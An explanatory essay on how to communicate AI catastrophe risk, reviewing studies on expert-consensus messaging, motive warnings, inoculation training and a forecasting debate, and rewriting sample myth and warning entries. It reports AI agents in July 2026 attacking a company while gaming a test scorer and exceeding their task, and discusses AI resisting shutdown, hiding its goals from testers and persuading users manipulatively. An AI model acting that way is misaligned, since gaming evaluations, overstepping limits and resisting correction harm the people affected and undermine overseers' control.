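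Koehler found the same thing with film reviews, though the effects were smaller. People who saw a count of the reviews plus the best and worst quotations estimated the average score of acclaimed films at 88.4 out of 100, compared with 90.0 for people who saw only the count. In a later version, when people had to rate each quotation first, the gap grew to about five points. A heated television debate holds people's attention better than a table does, so it might blur their picture of expert opinion even more.

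How much a pair of opposing quotations about AI misleads readers depends on the question. In Field's survey of AI experts, more than three-quarters agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so a pair would make that majority look like an even split. Opinion was more evenly divided on whether people overstate those risks, so a pair would mislead less there. When the question is how likely doom is, quoting one expert who expects it and another who calls it science fiction leaves out the median researcher, whose estimate of 5% fits neither view.

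Showing the whole distribution of expert opinion is better, and it changes what readers think experts believe. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, about 3,500 people read a message saying that scientists agree that climate change is real and that it is a crisis. Compared with a control group, their estimates of scientific agreement were 0.47 standard deviations higher on whether climate change is real and 0.23 higher on whether it is a crisis. Their own belief that it is a crisis hardly changed (0.04).

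So a message of this kind can help people pass the spread test without changing their own estimates much. That may be reasonable for AI catastrophe, because learning that expert estimates range from under 1% to over 50% is a good reason to be less sure of your own estimate, but not to adopt any particular figure. However, the climate experiment concerned a strong consensus, and people may find a wide spread of opinions harder to absorb than a single percentage.

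### Warnings about motives

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a short warning given to people before they talked with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. The general warning explained that AI systems can have motives beyond accuracy and may present information selectively. In one experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy, and in the other, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions. Some people in the second experiment were also told which way the chatbot had been instructed to push them.

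Across both experiments, Orchinik and Rand found that warnings cut the change in people's attitudes by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%), which they calculated by averaging percentage reductions. On a 100-point scale, the warnings reduced the change by 2.06 points. The average change without a warning was 8.42 points, so the reduction looks closer to a quarter, although the two averages may weight the experiments differently.

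Telling people which side the chatbot was on had no detectable effect beyond that of a general warning. In the second experiment, the general warning reduced the change by 3.23 points and the specific one by 3.50. This makes sense, because people can work out which side a persuasive chatbot is on after talking with it for a few minutes. Readers of a myth list can also see which way the writer leans, but they might learn more from the name of a donor, which they can't infer from the text.

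These experiments measured resistance, which is useful only if people resist the right things. In the housing experiment, the chatbot used facts with some people and emotional appeals with others. A warning that sharpened judgement should have weakened the emotional appeals more than the factual ones, but the warning's effect did not vary significantly across topics and types of appeal. The comparison may have been too imprecise to detect a difference. Orchinik and Rand also found no significant loss of trust in AI generally, which suggests that the warning didn't make people distrust everything. But they didn't test whether it would make people reject a chatbot that was telling the truth.

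Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, also found that people can become less trusting of AI without becoming more confident about when to rely on it. They gave some of 500 participants a structured explanation of the risks of using AI for health information. It lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations compared with a standard disclaimer, but did not increase confidence overall. It was linked to greater confidence only among people who already knew more about AI.

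People may also notice a conflict of interest and ignore it. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, participants read about someone who disagreed with a scientist's claim. That person's stake in the matter did not significantly affect belief in the claim, but their expertise lowered belief slightly. Disclosing a conflict can also make matters worse if it leads advisers to exaggerate, as it did in the jar-of-coins experiment.

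A short note about a source's motives is easy to add and probably makes readers more cautious. For AI catastrophe, it should appear on warnings as well as reassurances. If only companies' pages carried one, readers would discount the companies' side of the argument and take the other at face value.

### Teaching people to spot misleading techniques

Inoculating people against a particular conclusion can protect a false belief as easily as a true one. Some researchers instead teach people to recognise techniques, such as emotional manipulation, that writers on any side can use. A well-known example is *Bad News*, an online game in which players take the role of someone who spreads misinformation.

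Researchers evaluating such training have to check whether people get better at telling true claims from false ones or just become more suspicious of all claims. Suppose someone reads ten true headlines and ten false ones. Before the training, they believe seven of the true ones and four of the false ones, so they judge 13 correctly. Afterward, they believe five true ones and two false ones, which is again 13 correct. A test that used only false headlines would show an improvement from six out of ten to eight, even though the person had only become more suspicious of headlines in general.

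The Bad News game seems mostly to make players more suspicious. *Re-examining the bad news game*, a reanalysis by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, found that in all but two cases, the game increased suspicion without improving players' ability to tell true news from false. One of the exceptions was a survey of more than 14,000 players, with no control group, in which that ability improved by 0.17 standard deviations while suspicion rose by 0.40. A separate test in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* also found more suspicion and little or no improvement in telling true news from false. The added suspicion is a problem because people already tend to doubt some true news, as *Spotting false news and doubting true news* found in a review of many experiments.

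Results for inoculation in general are better. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, which found that inoculation improved discrimination without causing general distrust. It also cites five studies, with 7,286 people, of inoculation against emotional manipulation. The training helped people recognise the manipulation, but because emotional messages can be true, it helped them tell true from false only when the researchers also reminded them to think about accuracy.

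The gains can also be narrow. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, training focused on accuracy improved people's judgement by 0.11 standard deviations when false statements argued for delaying climate action. It did not improve their judgement of true statements, or of false statements that supported climate action.

A more recent experiment used a fairer measure from the start. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) reports a study of 749 people in July 2026, some of whom read a briefing on misleading strategies. The main outcome was how much more believable people found true claims than false ones, which doesn't change if a briefing makes them doubt everything equally. The conclusion, given in the title, is encouraging for written briefings, though the claims were still ones already known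 to be true or false.

Training could teach readers of AI messages to recognize techniques that both sides use, such as rebutting only the weakest version of an argument or stating a forecast as a fact. Researchers could then test people on verifiable claims about AI, such as what the agents did in the Hugging Face attack. But whoever designs the training chooses the techniques, so a company could teach readers to dismiss any vivid description of catastrophe as "fearmongering", or an advocacy group could teach them to dismiss any doubt as "denial".

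### Eight weeks of argument

Structured debate between opponents is the only one of these practices that researchers have tested on AI catastrophe itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports that in the 2023 debate between sceptics and worried specialists, the median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. The two groups' median estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 still barely moved, ending at 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the worried group.

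Even this small movement was not all due to the debate. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited increased attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. The project had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the estimates would have changed without discussion.

The participants did learn where they disagreed. They differed over how soon AI would far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill every human, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the many species that died out after humans, who were more intelligent, arrived, and it put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps.

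The two groups also agreed on some points. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%, counting large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon the harm would come and how severe it would be. Many sceptics also found their own low figures worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Readers who saw only the 0.12% and 20% figures would miss this common ground.

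The question that the institute expected to close about a twentieth of the gap was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, would find before 2030 that AI systems could act autonomously in certain ways, including by avoiding deactivation. Another informative question was whether participants' own peers would change their minds by 2030. Following their peers could be sensible, since the peers may have seen new evidence, but it could also be conformity.

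Nobody yet knows whether the project improved anyone's calibration about catastrophe. Many participants stressed that they weren't making confident predictions about the distant future. Few people can spend 80 hours on such a debate, but a writer can summarize its results in a paragraph or two.

### Rewriting a myth and a warning

"Myth: AI will wipe out humanity. Fact: AI is just a tool" contains no date, probability or reason. Putting the fact first would not help, since the order of myth and fact makes little difference. An AI company could replace it with this entry:

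> Could AI wipe out humanity, or permanently take control from people? Nobody knows. The strongest version of this worry is that an AI system far more capable than people could have a badly specified goal and resist being switched off. In July 2026, AI agents attacked a real company while trying to cheat on a test, although nobody had told them to. People then shut the agents down. Sceptics add that the world usually changes slowly, and that killing every human would be hard even for very advanced AI. Estimates vary widely. In 2023, specialists chosen because they were worried gave a 20% chance of extinction or permanent collapse by 2100, while forecasters and specialists chosen because they were sceptical gave 0.12%, or about 1 in 800. In a survey of AI researchers that year, the median estimate for extinction or a similarly severe loss of control was 5%, with no end date. We sell AI, so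 we benefit if you worry less. We would worry more if independent testers found that AI systems could keep running after people tried to shut them down, and less if much more capable systems still accepted correction in tests designed to encourage resistance.

The revised wording omits "just a tool" because the phrase doesn't address the worry. A system that people own and direct can still do things they never wanted.

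The title of Soares and Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, needs the opposite correction. It presents a forecast as a certainty. Even after Soares spoke at Harvard, the median estimate in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* was 70%, and that assumed that almost nobody would restrain AI companies. A campaign group that shared the book's view could write:

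> We think that if anyone builds AI far more capable than people, it is very likely (over 90%) to kill everyone. Nobody knows how to give such a system exactly the goals people want, and almost any other goal would give it a reason to resist correction. The AI agents that attacked a company in July 2026 went outside their assigned task, which fits our argument, but they were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and people stopped them. Today's AI also learns from human writing, which may help it understand human values. Most experts who have given a number are less worried than we are. The median AI researcher in a 2023 survey said 5%, with no end date. Specialists chosen that year because they were worried gave 20% for extinction or permanent collapse by 2100. Those figures include the chance that nobody builds such a system, so they should be lower than ours, but that doesn't explain the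 whole gap. We rely on donations from people who share our fears. We would worry less if researchers could reliably check an AI system's goals before it became too powerful to correct, and more if systems regularly hid their goals from the people testing them.

The 90% figure is made up for this example, and a real group should give its own. The warning is still alarming, as it should be if the group believes it, but a newcomer can now see that the group holds a minority view and why.

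Some parts of these entries have experimental support. Putting numbers beside words such as "very likely" helps readers understand what the writer means. Giving a range reduces trust only slightly, and balanced texts can increase trust among people who start out doubtful. A summary of expert opinion gives readers a more accurate picture than a pair of opposing quotations. The sentence about the author's interest has weaker support. Orchinik and Rand showed that warnings about motives reduce persuasion, but they did not show that the warnings improve accuracy, and they tested chatbots rather than web pages.

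Other parts rest on judgement, because no experiment described here isolated the effect of stating the strongest form of a claim, dating the estimates or saying what would change the writer's mind. The case for dates comes from the forecasters' debate, where the gap between the two groups depended heavily on the period and the outcome. Nobody has tested the complete entries either. The company's version is about 20 times as long as the myth it replaces, and readers who stop after the first paragraph will miss all the numbers.

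Choosing evidence also requires judgement, and a writer with a conflict of interest could still pick weak arguments for the other side. To guard against this, a company could ask a researcher worried about AI risk whether the entry states the case for concern fairly, and a campaign group could ask a sceptic. This standard is realistic, because the forecasters in the 2023 debate could summarise their opponents' arguments well without agreeing with them.
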